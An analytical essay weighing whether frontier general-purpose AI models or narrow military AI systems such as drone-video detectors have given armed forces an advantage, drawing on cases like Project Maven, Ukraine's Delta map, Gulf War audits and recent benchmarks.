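# Frontier general-purpose models and narrow military AI: which has given armed forces an advantage

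## The two kinds of military AI and the steps from finding a target to hitting it

Military artificial intelligence is software that learns from data and then does part of a military task, such as picking out vehicles in drone video, steering a missile, translating an intercepted call or drafting a plan. The label covers so many systems that Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, asked researchers and officials to name the specific system they mean instead, since an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. Claims of success can be unclear for the same reason. A ministry or company that credits "AI" may mean a small camera module on a drone or a model in a data center on another continent.

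Developers train a narrow military AI system for one military job, such as detecting vehicles, scoring suspects or steering a drone. A frontier general-purpose model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, trained on very broad data and usable for many tasks without being rebuilt. Familiar examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Most are language models, which read and write text, and often images and code.

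Writers on AI governance separate the two kinds in much the same way. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) excludes "fixed-purpose" systems, such as image classifiers, from the general-purpose class. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that frontier models are only the most capable members of that class, so a model can be general-purpose without being near the frontier. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no threshold of size or computing power, which is sensible because the frontier keeps moving, but it also includes the best models in specialized fields. By that definition, the best drone-targeting software would count as frontier AI, and it would no longer make sense to ask which kind helps armies more.

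The question matters because the answer would affect how states treat AI. If a lead in frontier models gave decisive military power, governments would treat those models as weapons, guarding them, denying them to rivals and perhaps taking risks to stay ahead. If the gains are spread over many cheap systems that a competent workshop can build, governments would treat AI as a widely useful technology, closer to engines or electronics. Wood and colleagues lean toward the second view and quote the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity, computers, or the internal combustion engine". Scharre uses "general-purpose" to describe the whole field, including small detectors, rather than the large models specifically. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, buys both kinds of AI.

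### How the two kinds differ

Narrow systems learn from labeled examples of what they must recognize. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues calculated that this is a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed and doubted that it is enough for a weapon, though they granted that the engineers probably chose the frames carefully. VisDrone, a standard collection in civilian research of pictures taken by drones in 14 Chinese cities, holds about 10,000 still images and 262,000 video frames, with more than 2.6 million marked objects, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026).

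General-purpose models learn from vast amounts of unlabeled text and pictures, but this broad training does not always help them interpret aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested general detectors, which look for whatever object the user names, and traced many of their failures to training on ground-level photographs. These detectors learn to recognize a car by its wheels and a building by its facade, neither of which is visible from straight above.

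Size determines where each kind of model can run. *SDG-Track* (2025) timed YOLO11, a popular family of detectors, on a small onboard computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. At a reduced picture size, the smallest version processed about 121 frames a second and the largest 29. At full camera resolution, the smallest slowed to 24 and the largest ran out of memory. A frontier model is too large for such a computer, so it runs in a data center and users reach it over a network.

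Ukrainian developers chose to build small AI models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes an industry that trains these models on small datasets to run on cheap chips. The defense ministry's own team reported that several specialized models were much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model, though this comes from operational experience, not a controlled trial. Cost also favors small models. A CSIS researcher explains in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that most strike drones fly only once, so nobody wants to put an expensive computer on them.

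Delay also matters when the target is moving. A truck at 60 kilometers an hour covers about 17 meters every second. A detector that works at 30 frames a second sees it again about every half meter, while a system that needs three seconds to answer aims about 50 meters behind it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) shows the effect in flight tests where five models steered a small commercial drone toward targets ranging from an egg to another drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at approaching and searching, but both it and Claude Opus 5, which had tracked well in simulation, lost the moving target in the real world, where the video and command links added delay to every step. A model with only 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which the researchers had tuned for the task, answered in 0.6 seconds and succeeded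 in 55 percent of its real flights. The percentages are rough because there were only five flights for each combination of model and task, but the evidence that delay played a role is harder to dismiss.

A remote model also needs a connection, and an enemy can jam the link, cut the cable or bomb the data center. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason for running military models on local machines.

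The two kinds of AI also make different errors. A narrow system makes mistakes when its input no longer resembles its training data. CSIS lists inflatable decoys, camouflage, fog, snow and darkness as causes. The Ukrainian ministry's team first trained its models on footage from roadside cameras, which worked while Russian columns were driving along highways in 2022. Once the front settled and the footage came from drones, those models became much less useful. The solution is to train on new data, which can be quick to collect. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognizes aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone.

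General-purpose models can fluently describe an object that is not in the picture. This error is common enough that *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) tunes separate small models to catch it. General-purpose models are also poor at identifying small objects. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best score on crowded drone images, 52 percent, and an open model with 14 billion parameters came within a point of it. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a meta-analysis of tests on aerial video, likewise found that greater scale improved results little. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading language models on military decisions and found serious gaps throughout their reasoning, which were worst among open models when the terrain was complex or the forces were unequal.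 Laboratories replace their models every few months, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the types of error.

### One truck, six steps

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the surface of the Earth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts how the phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess". The six words are now part of US Air Force doctrine. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists them as the steps for attacking a target that nobody had planned for, and notes that the sequence is commonly called the kill chain.

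Suppose a reconnaissance drone is filming a road and a truck comes into view. A person or software must notice it among trees, sheds and other traffic. This step, finding, yields only a possible target. The next step, identification, establishes whether the truck belongs to an army or a farmer, exactly where it is and where it is heading. The position must be accurate enough for aiming, and the sensors must keep the truck in view. If they lose it behind a treeline, the crew has to fix its position again and may have to find it again.

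An analyst then nominates the truck, which means proposing it as a target for approval. Staff choose a weapon from those within reach, such as a strike drone, a howitzer or an aircraft. They also check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of places that forces may not hit, estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby, and obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this stage can be the longest. The crew confirms that the truck is hostile and strikes it. Afterwards somebody checks whether the truck is destroyed or needs a second attack. Real attacks are less orderly. An armed drone may find and fix a target almost at once, and staffs work on several steps at the same time to save minutes.

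| Step | Air Force term | What narrow AI can do | What a general-purpose model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Find | Scan video, radar or sound for vehicles | Search messages and reports for mentions of them |
| Identify | Fix, track | Label the vehicle and follow it between frames | Describe the picture, slowly and less reliably when the object is small |
| Nominate | Target | Score and rank possible targets | Summarize the evidence for an analyst |
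| Choose a weapon | Target | Match weapons to targets | Draft and compare plans |
| Strike | Engage | Steer the weapon over the last stretch | Little against a moving target, because of delay |
| Check | Assess | Compare images from before and after | Write up the damage from images and reports |

The table records only what each kind of AI can do, not what it has done in a war. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defense institute, lists AI tools for every stage from spotting objects to assessing the damage, but does not specify which kind of AI each tool uses.

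The two kinds of AI differ most in the strike itself. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance module costs about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a moving truck in the zoomed-in picture and flips a switch. Then one algorithm follows the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. All of this runs on the drone, so jamming the radio link does not stop it.

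Software with no AI of either kind can speed up some steps, so a shorter kill chain is not by itself evidence that AI helped. Kropyva, a program that Ukrainian volunteers built in 2014, takes the coordinates a soldier enters, passes them to the nearest available artillery battery and supplies the aiming data. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, it makes the time from order to strike up to ten times shorter, and 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units use it. CSIS describes the volunteers' software of those years as modern data engineering without machine learning.

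### Three cases on the border

Many real systems fall between the two definitions. The most useful test is whether users can give the system, as delivered, a quite different job by typing a new instruction, or whether an engineer would have to retrain it.

Some developers tune language models on military text. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, took an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which anyone can download, run and adapt, and trained it further on US doctrine, government documents and defense news. The tuned model answered 86 percent of multiple-choice questions on defense correctly, compared with 72 percent for the original model and 92 percent for an untuned GPT-5. GPT-5 had also screened the questions, which may have inflated its score. FitzGerald and colleagues at the company EdgeRunner AI tuned a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model in the same way. They report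 that it matches GPT-5 on most of their military tests and runs on a machine that needs no network connection.

"Parity" is a generous description. The cyber test had 142 questions, written by hand by a former Army specialist, and the tuned model's error at the middle reasoning setting was 39 percent higher than GPT-5's. The company scored this as a tie because the uncertainty was larger than the difference, but a test that small could miss a real gap.

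Both tuned models largely kept their general abilities. A user can ask either one to summarize a report, explain a maintenance procedure or do arithmetic, so they count as general-purpose models, though not frontier ones. If an army gets most of what it needs from a tuned 20-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, then language models are useful in war, but a lead at the frontier is worth less than it seems.

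Small vision models adapted from general ones look like the reverse case. *Memory-Augmented Multimodal Large Language Models for Small Object Understanding* (2026) presents SkyAnchor, a research system for drone video that combines a 3-billion-parameter open vision-language model with SAM 2, an open general tool for outlining objects. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers similarly adapt open-source vision models to save time and money. Such a detector counts as narrow once its developers have fitted it to one job, even if it began as a general model. This classification does give narrow AI some credit for other developers' broad training, since the detector would have taken longer and cost more to build without the open model. But that model is small and free to all sides, so the benefit comes from open research rather than from having the most capable model.

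Platforms are harder to classify because they contain both kinds of AI. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on the company's own material, Palantir's MetaConstellation uses vision models to detect and track objects, language software to read text feeds, and a window where analysts can type questions in plain language. Delta, Ukraine's shared live battle map, takes in detections from video and sound, along with output from a text-analysis tool that reads chats and intercepted calls. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform on which US forces join intelligence data and plan strikes, has included Claude alongside detection models. Labeling a whole platform "narrow" or "frontier" would assign its gains to one kind of AI without evidence of which part produced them. Credit for each step therefore goes to the part that did it. Where nobody has disclosed which part that was, the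 gain is credited to the platform and counts for neither kind.

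## How to judge which system produced a gain

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost very few soldiers. The Pentagon and its suppliers gave much of the credit to stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, checked their claims against strike records, damage reports and interviews with more than 100 pilots and planners. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) called many of the claims "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best available data, or unverifiable", but granted that some of the weapons may have performed better than any before them.

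Claims that AI gave an army an advantage need the same checks:

1. What did someone measure: speed, number of targets, accuracy, losses, ground held, or progress toward the aims of the war?
2. What is the baseline?
3. Which component did the work, and what else changed (munitions, sensors, crews, rules)?
4. Was the improved step the one that held up the rest?
5. Would a cheaper or older system have done as well?
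6. Who makes the claim, and what do they gain by it?

### From hours saved to a lasting edge

The easiest things to measure tend to matter least. Software can log its own speed, but judging whether a strike advanced a war's aims may take years. War on the Rocks' *Measuring War* argues that the purpose of fighting is to change an adversary's judgment, but that somewhere between strategy and execution, success comes to be measured in physical terms. The number of targets struck in the US campaign against Iran is one such physical measure.

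The choice of measure can change the apparent size of a gain severalfold, as civilian programming shows. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 software developers, found that AI tools together raised coding activity by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and finished releases by 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, new apps multiplied but their total use did not rise. The percentages may not carry over to war, but a threefold increase in the targets a staff nominates is closer to a rise in coding activity than to a rise in finished releases or use.

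Measuring speed also leaves out the quality of decisions. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* warns of a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster". Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes measuring whether a system makes the battlefield easier to understand and supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, which is harder than timing it.

Different levels of advantage need different evidence. The lowest level is saved work, which means producing the same product in fewer hours or with fewer people. Timesheets are enough to show it. The next level is an effect on battles, such as more enemy vehicles destroyed, fewer losses, or ground held that the army would otherwise have given up. Saved hours don't prove this, because a staff may use them on targets that hardly matter.

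The highest level is a lasting advantage that a rival cannot soon copy or counter, and only evidence over time can show it. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian jamming cut the accuracy rate of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A study that ended before the jamming would have shown a real gain but not how briefly it lasted.

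A language model that saves each analyst an hour a day may be well worth its price even if it produces a gain only at the lowest level. The argument for guarding frontier models as strategic weapons depends on gains at the highest level. Goldman and Grossman (2026) point out that AI is spreading widely and argue that the advantage comes from the ability to collect data, build models and deploy them. If they are right, an army could have a lasting edge over an enemy that uses the same model.

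Even a real advantage in battle may not win a war. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, drones have changed the battlefield but do not produce victory in land war on their own. DeWees (2018), in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, retells a probably apocryphal exchange in which an American colonel tells a Vietnamese colonel that the Americans never lost to the Vietnamese on the battlefield. The Vietnamese colonel, whose side had won the war, replies that this may be so.

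### The baseline and everything else that changed

CSIS recommends "uplift" studies, in which people do the same task with and without AI. Few exist for military work. In a simple search, CSIS found that only about 2 percent of benchmark studies of language models concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity.

Without such a study, people usually compare results before and after a tool is introduced, and so credit the tool with the effects of everything else that changed in between. Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid this by matching each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They also ran the method on coding tools without AI, to check that it did not show gains for every tool. An army could do something similar by giving software to one brigade some months before another.

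A poor baseline can make an ordinary result look remarkable. The F-117 stealth aircraft was the only type of strike aircraft in the Gulf War that was never lost or damaged. Stealth may have worked, but this record doesn't prove it. The strike aircraft that GAO reviewed were lost or damaged only 1.7 times per 1,000 strikes, and the F-117 flew fewer missions than any other type. GAO calculated that any aircraft flying so few missions would most probably have had no losses. The F-117 also flew only at night, and three conventional types that flew at least as many night strikes lost no aircraft at night either.

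Separating the effects of individual components is even harder. The coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target it fully destroyed, so the destruction can't be credited to guided bombs alone. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) examines the ground battle of 73 Easting, where a US cavalry regiment destroyed an Iraqi brigade and lost one vehicle to enemy fire. Many people credited the thermal sights on the Army's newest tanks, which worked in a sandstorm, but the Marines, whose tanks dated from the 1960s and had no such sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army.

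Biddle then used a detailed computer simulation of the battle, which analysts could rerun with one or two conditions changed. In the real battle, the Iraqis had made two mistakes. They parked their tanks behind piles of sand instead of digging them in, and their outposts gave no warning.

| What the analysts changed | US vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in | 5 |
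| Iraqis get a warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| US tanks have no thermal sights | 16 |
| No thermal sights, and Iraqis get a warning | 39 |
| No thermal sights and no US air supremacy | 40 |
| US units arrive strung out | More than 25 |

The sights saved 14 vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes and about 37 when they had a warning, so no single number describes what the sights contributed. They did little good against an enemy who avoided both mistakes. Biddle accepts that a simulation is weaker evidence than a battle, but it is plausible that the value of AI software that spots vehicles also depends on how well the enemy hides them and on whether anyone has a weapon within range.

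In Ukraine, many things changed at the same time. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Starlink satellite internet grew from about 5,000 terminals in early 2022 to as many as 200,000 in October 2025, while drones multiplied and jamming spread. They credit satellite links with cutting the time from detection to strike to under five minutes, the Kropyva and Delta software with also shortening that time, and AI filters with reducing decision time from days to minutes. All three probably helped, but we can't credit each of them with the whole gain.

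The label "AI" also makes it harder to tell which system produced a gain. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that Ukrainians use it for most software that steers a drone over the last stretch, although the simplest versions just follow a patch of contrast and use no machine learning. Other drones lack some of the AI they were supposed to carry. The Ukrainian outlet Espreso describes a November 2025 presentation on drones from the German company Helsing that were meant to have three AI components but did not have all of them installed. Only a quarter of Helsing's HX-2 drones launched successfully in one regiment's front-line tests, and three sources blamed mechanical problems with the launch equipment. Launch failures of that kind are not evidence that the AI performed badly, and a hit can't be credited to an AI component that wasn't installed.

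### When one step holds up the rest

Suppose a tool speeds up only part of a process. Computer engineers calculate the effect on the whole with this formula:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of total time that the tool affects, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. However large k is, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). For example, a tool that affects a fifth of the total time can make the whole process at most 1.25 times faster.

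In this invented example, an intelligence team takes ten hours to turn drone footage into a finished target report: six searching images, two writing, and two on checks and approval. Vision software makes the search ten times faster, which cuts the total to 4.6 hours. A language model then makes the writing five times faster, which cuts the total to 3.0 hours. With only the language model, the report would have taken 8.4 hours.

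| What the team buys first | Hours after first purchase | Hours after both | Speed-up credited to vision software | Speed-up credited to language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision software | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.17 times | 1.53 times |
| Language model | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.80 times | 1.19 times |

The language model does the same work in both rows. Its measured contribution rises from 1.19 to 1.53 times only because the vision software has already shortened the rest of the process. A supplier whose product is added later can therefore quote a larger multiple for the same saving. Hours saved are the fairer measure here, since the language model saves 1.6 and the vision software 5.4 in either order.

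That works when one team does the steps in turn. When a separate team does each step, as in a busy headquarters, output depends on the slowest team. In the invented example, such a headquarters would finish a report every six hours, because the search takes that long, and a language model would not increase output. Vision software would raise the pace to one report every two hours. Adding a language model would still not increase output, because the checks also take two hours.

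Demirer and colleagues also found that people still had to review and release what AI wrote, and that those stages limited total output. In war, the slow stage might be legal review or the supply of shells, since a longer list of targets doesn't help a battery that has run out of ammunition.

### Cheaper and older alternatives

GAO found no apparent link between the cost of an aircraft or bomb and its performance in the Gulf War. Among the strategic targets each aircraft helped attack, the ratio of full successes to shortfalls was 1.4 for the F-117, 1.5 for the much cheaper F-16 and 3.2 for the older F-111F. These ratios are rough because intelligence analysts had assessed the damage to only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and several types of aircraft had often attacked the same target. Planners also preferred the F-117 for high-value sites such as command centers, so it may have had a harder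 job than the F-16 despite their similar ratios. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attacked the auditors' conclusions as bad military advice, but the magazine's publisher, the Air Force Association, is not neutral.

The right comparison for an AI system is the best cheap alternative available at the time. A drone that trails a fiber-optic cable also avoids radio jamming, so the gain from guidance software is only what it adds beyond the cable, such as greater range or freedom of movement. For passing coordinates to artillery, the comparison is ordinary software like Kropyva. A frontier language model has to beat the small, tuned models that an army can run on its own machines.

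### Who makes the claim

Armies have good reason to hide how their systems work and where they fail. GAO issued its full findings in a classified report in 1996, five years after the war, and the Pentagon later released about 85 percent of the material. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers said the HX-2 had several shortcomings but declined to make them public.

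Secrecy can also hide successes, and it probably hides some more than others. A unit can post video of a drone strike the same day, but the public will not see an analyst find a useful sentence in an intercepted call. The open record may therefore understate how much language models help intelligence services, so a lack of public proof is weaker evidence against these models than against drone software.

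Companies need orders and investors, so they may overstate their results. In January 2026 Helsing called the documented hit rate of the HX-2 drone's first flights "encouraging" and denied reports of frequent launch failures, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026). It also said it was too early to judge the drone's performance at the front. When DW asked for the current hit rate in late April, the company did not respond. Without a number, the word "encouraging" is nearly worthless as evidence. CSIS complains more broadly that AI companies cannot yet prove their products' effects beyond marketing and demonstrations.

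Governments at war have reason to exaggerate what their weapons can do, because they want to frighten enemies and reassure allies. The analyst Stacie Pettyjohn told the trade publication Breaking Defense that Russian industry often makes "pretty outlandish claims" about its weapons, especially autonomous ones, and that they perform much worse in practice. Ukraine also has a motive to exaggerate, because it presents itself to foreign companies as a place to test products in combat. Critics of a war can also exaggerate a system's role if blaming a machine attracts more attention than blaming an order.

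A claim can be unreliable even when several organizations repeat it. After the Gulf War, the Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor all reported that 80 percent of F-117 bombs had hit. GAO put the figure between 41 and 60 percent, partly because some reported hits had no supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. The three organizations shared an interest in the higher number, so their agreement added little evidence.

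Auditors with access to classified files can best correct the record, but their reports come late. Contracts and budgets show what a government bought, but not whether it worked. Statements that hurt the speaker's own interests deserve extra weight, as do figures that opponents agree on. Soldiers who use a system know its faults but see only their own part of the front. People who leak documents to the press have their own motives.

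Reporters can also watch a system in use. DW's reporter saw an HX-2 fail to start, take off on a later attempt and abandon its mission in cloudy weather. The crew hit a truck on the next deployment, after the reporter had left, and showed the video as proof. This is better evidence than a press release, but two flights are far too few to estimate a hit rate.

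## Finding targets in drone and satellite images

An object detector takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To build one, people first draw and label boxes around the objects in thousands of pictures. A training program then has a neural network predict boxes for the same pictures and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. The network can misplace a box, mislabel it, or report an object that isn't there. Labeling is the main expense. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) cites prices of 10 to 50 cents a box and estimates $10,800 for a system that recognizes 100 kinds of object.

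YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors predict every box and label in a single pass through one network. This made them fast enough for live video when the first version appeared in 2016, as Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*.

Testers usually count a model's box around an object as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. This rule can be too strict for war. Liezenga and colleagues found cases where the person's box included a tank's gun barrel and the model's did not, which lowered the model's score even though it had found the tank.

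### Why most alarms can be false

The user sets a threshold, and the software shows only the boxes whose confidence is above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, such as sheds and haystacks flagged as vehicles, but causes the software to miss more real vehicles.

The balance also depends on how rare vehicles are. In an invented example, software checks 100,000 pictures. At the low threshold, it flags 90 percent of the pictures that contain a vehicle and 1 percent of those that don't. At the high threshold, it flags 70 percent and 0.1 percent.

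| Pictures with a vehicle | Threshold | Vehicles found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Low | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | High | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 10,000 | Low | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 10,000 | High | 7,000 | 90 | 99% |

The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of pictures that contain a vehicle, r is the share of those pictures that the detector flags, and f is the share of empty pictures that it flags by mistake. When p is very small, false alarms outnumber correct detections even if f is low.

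The detector in the first row classifies 99 percent of all the pictures correctly, but 92 percent of its alarms are false. Readers can therefore learn little from an "accuracy" figure without also knowing the number of false alarms and the kind of ground photographed.

### Project Maven, from Somalia to Ukraine

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch, according to an early article from West Point's Modern War Institute. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team began with six members, and that advisers had told the department to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where occasional failures would not be disastrous.

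*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that is the source for much of the public record of what followed. A colleague of Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared in drone video. By the end of 2017 the team had detectors running in Somalia, but the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it.

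A contractor later helped the operators get some use out of Maven. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a much better figure from Defense One, which reported about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. Both figures could be true. They may describe different places or measures, and a detector can label most objects correctly even if most of its alarms are false. Manson's figure better explains why operators would unplug the detector.

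Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested, but the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought the company maintaining them. That year Maven also began training models on satellite photographs, since an enemy is less likely to shoot down or jam a satellite than a drone.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the new detections in the summer of 2020 at its base in North Carolina. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher.

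Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By May, Kraus reports, the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a name that avoided implying that the United States was fighting Russia. These often included the elevation, the time and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

Those are counts of possible targets, not hits, and nobody has published how many the corps would have found without Maven. Satellites, analysts and the software that displayed the detections all contributed, but frontier language models had no part at the start. The corps was already passing targets six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and narrow models searched the images. The display software became the Maven Smart System, which has reportedly since supported the US campaign against Iran.

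Maven's detectors were less accurate than people. According to Bloomberg figures that the Kyiv Independent cites, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 percent, and 30 percent in snow. Its advantage was searching far more images, which makes the human check important. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that speed a person is unlikely to catch many errors.

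### Delta and its shared map

Ukrainian volunteers began Delta as a map. In 2014 their group, Aerorosvidka, was using small drones to find targets for artillery, but the coordinates passed through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns were ready. Delta now combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images, according to Méheut and Konovalova's New York Times article *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) reports that engineers are also adding to Delta a NATO model of Russian troop movements, which its creator first built to study endangered birds.

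James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American group that assists Ukraine, describes the process in an account for the Modern War Institute. An operator watches perhaps 30 live videos in Vezha, Delta's video module. Avengers, the defense ministry's detection software, searches the connected videos in the background and flashes an alert when it finds a probable vehicle. A person looks at the picture and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, which may be "howitzer", "car" or "unknown". The operator then adds it to a map layer with its coordinates, the time, the image and the reporting user's name.

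Every crew with permission sees the object at once. A drone team can check whether it has the range and the right explosive while the reconnaissance crew keeps watching, and the local commander can approve the attack without asking a distant headquarters. Méheut and Konovalova watched this happen in an underground command post. A colored frame on the screen marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and a duty officer logged the coordinates. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, and the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.

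A battalion chief of staff told the two reporters that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported a position, and now needs three to five. This is a large gain, but the time is measured from the report, when a person or system has already found the target. The gain is therefore evidence that the shared map and the delegated authority to shoot sped up firing, not that automatic detection did.

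Delta's scale is easier to establish than the AI's share of the work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports that Delta handles more than 75,000 video streams a day and 8 million new map objects a month. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says the detection system processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both, the AI searches only about 4 percent of Delta's streams.

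People probably still find most of what Delta displays, as an older figure also suggests. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, Avengers was finding 12,000 pieces of equipment a week in September 2024. Ten times that rate would still be less than 7 percent of the objects that now enter the map each month.

The same caution applies to strike counts. Confirmed drone strikes recorded in Delta rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The count covers hits on soldiers, shelters and vehicles, as well as drones shot down. Units earn rewards for the strikes they record. The ministry does not report how many strikes began with an automatic detection.

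The ministry claims that the system detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. Andreasen makes the narrower claim that it detects 70 percent of the vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each detection. RBC-Ukraine reported that in October 2025 the defense minister had described the 70 percent as "recognition accuracy", which could instead mean how often the system's labels are correct. DroneXL (2026) notes that nobody outside the system has audited the number. None of these accounts gives a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many alerts an operator must dismiss for each real vehicle.

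Andreasen's account is useful because he saw the system at work, though he also wants the US Army to license it. He credits much of its success to organization. At an exercise in Germany, a platoon-sized group of Ukrainians using Delta stopped an American armored brigade that had far more firepower. He says the American crews often saw parts of the fight, but the information moved too slowly through their formation.

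### General models on overhead images

The alternative to a trained detector is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. A user could ask it in plain words to find anything, without first labeling examples.

The most recent detailed comparison tested how well models assess disaster damage, a task similar to assessing the damage from a military strike. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, compared Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with SIREN, a system they built with 0.11 billion parameters. SIREN uses one network to outline buildings and roads, small classifiers to classify their condition, and ordinary code to do the counting. The table shows the average counting error per pair of before-and-after images, so lower is better.

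| | SIREN | Best of four retrained satellite models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 2.90 | 3.15 | 4.74 | 5.97 | 9.31 |
| Destroyed buildings | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.84 | 3.00 | 3.27 |
| Blocked roads | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Destroyed homes | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| Seconds for eight questions | 0.64 | 1.67 | 35.8 | 98.0 | – |

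On the questions in the third and fourth rows of errors, Claude had no special training but still beat all four satellite models that the researchers had retrained for each question. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on both questions than a program that always answers zero. To answer eight questions about an area of 100 square kilometers, SIREN would need about 1.6 minutes, Claude 1.5 hours and GPT about 4 hours, including network delay for the two general models.

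The comparison favors SIREN because its developers trained it on the same collection of disasters that the test images came from. They also tested it on three new disasters, where it again beat the satellite models, but they did not run Claude or GPT on those.

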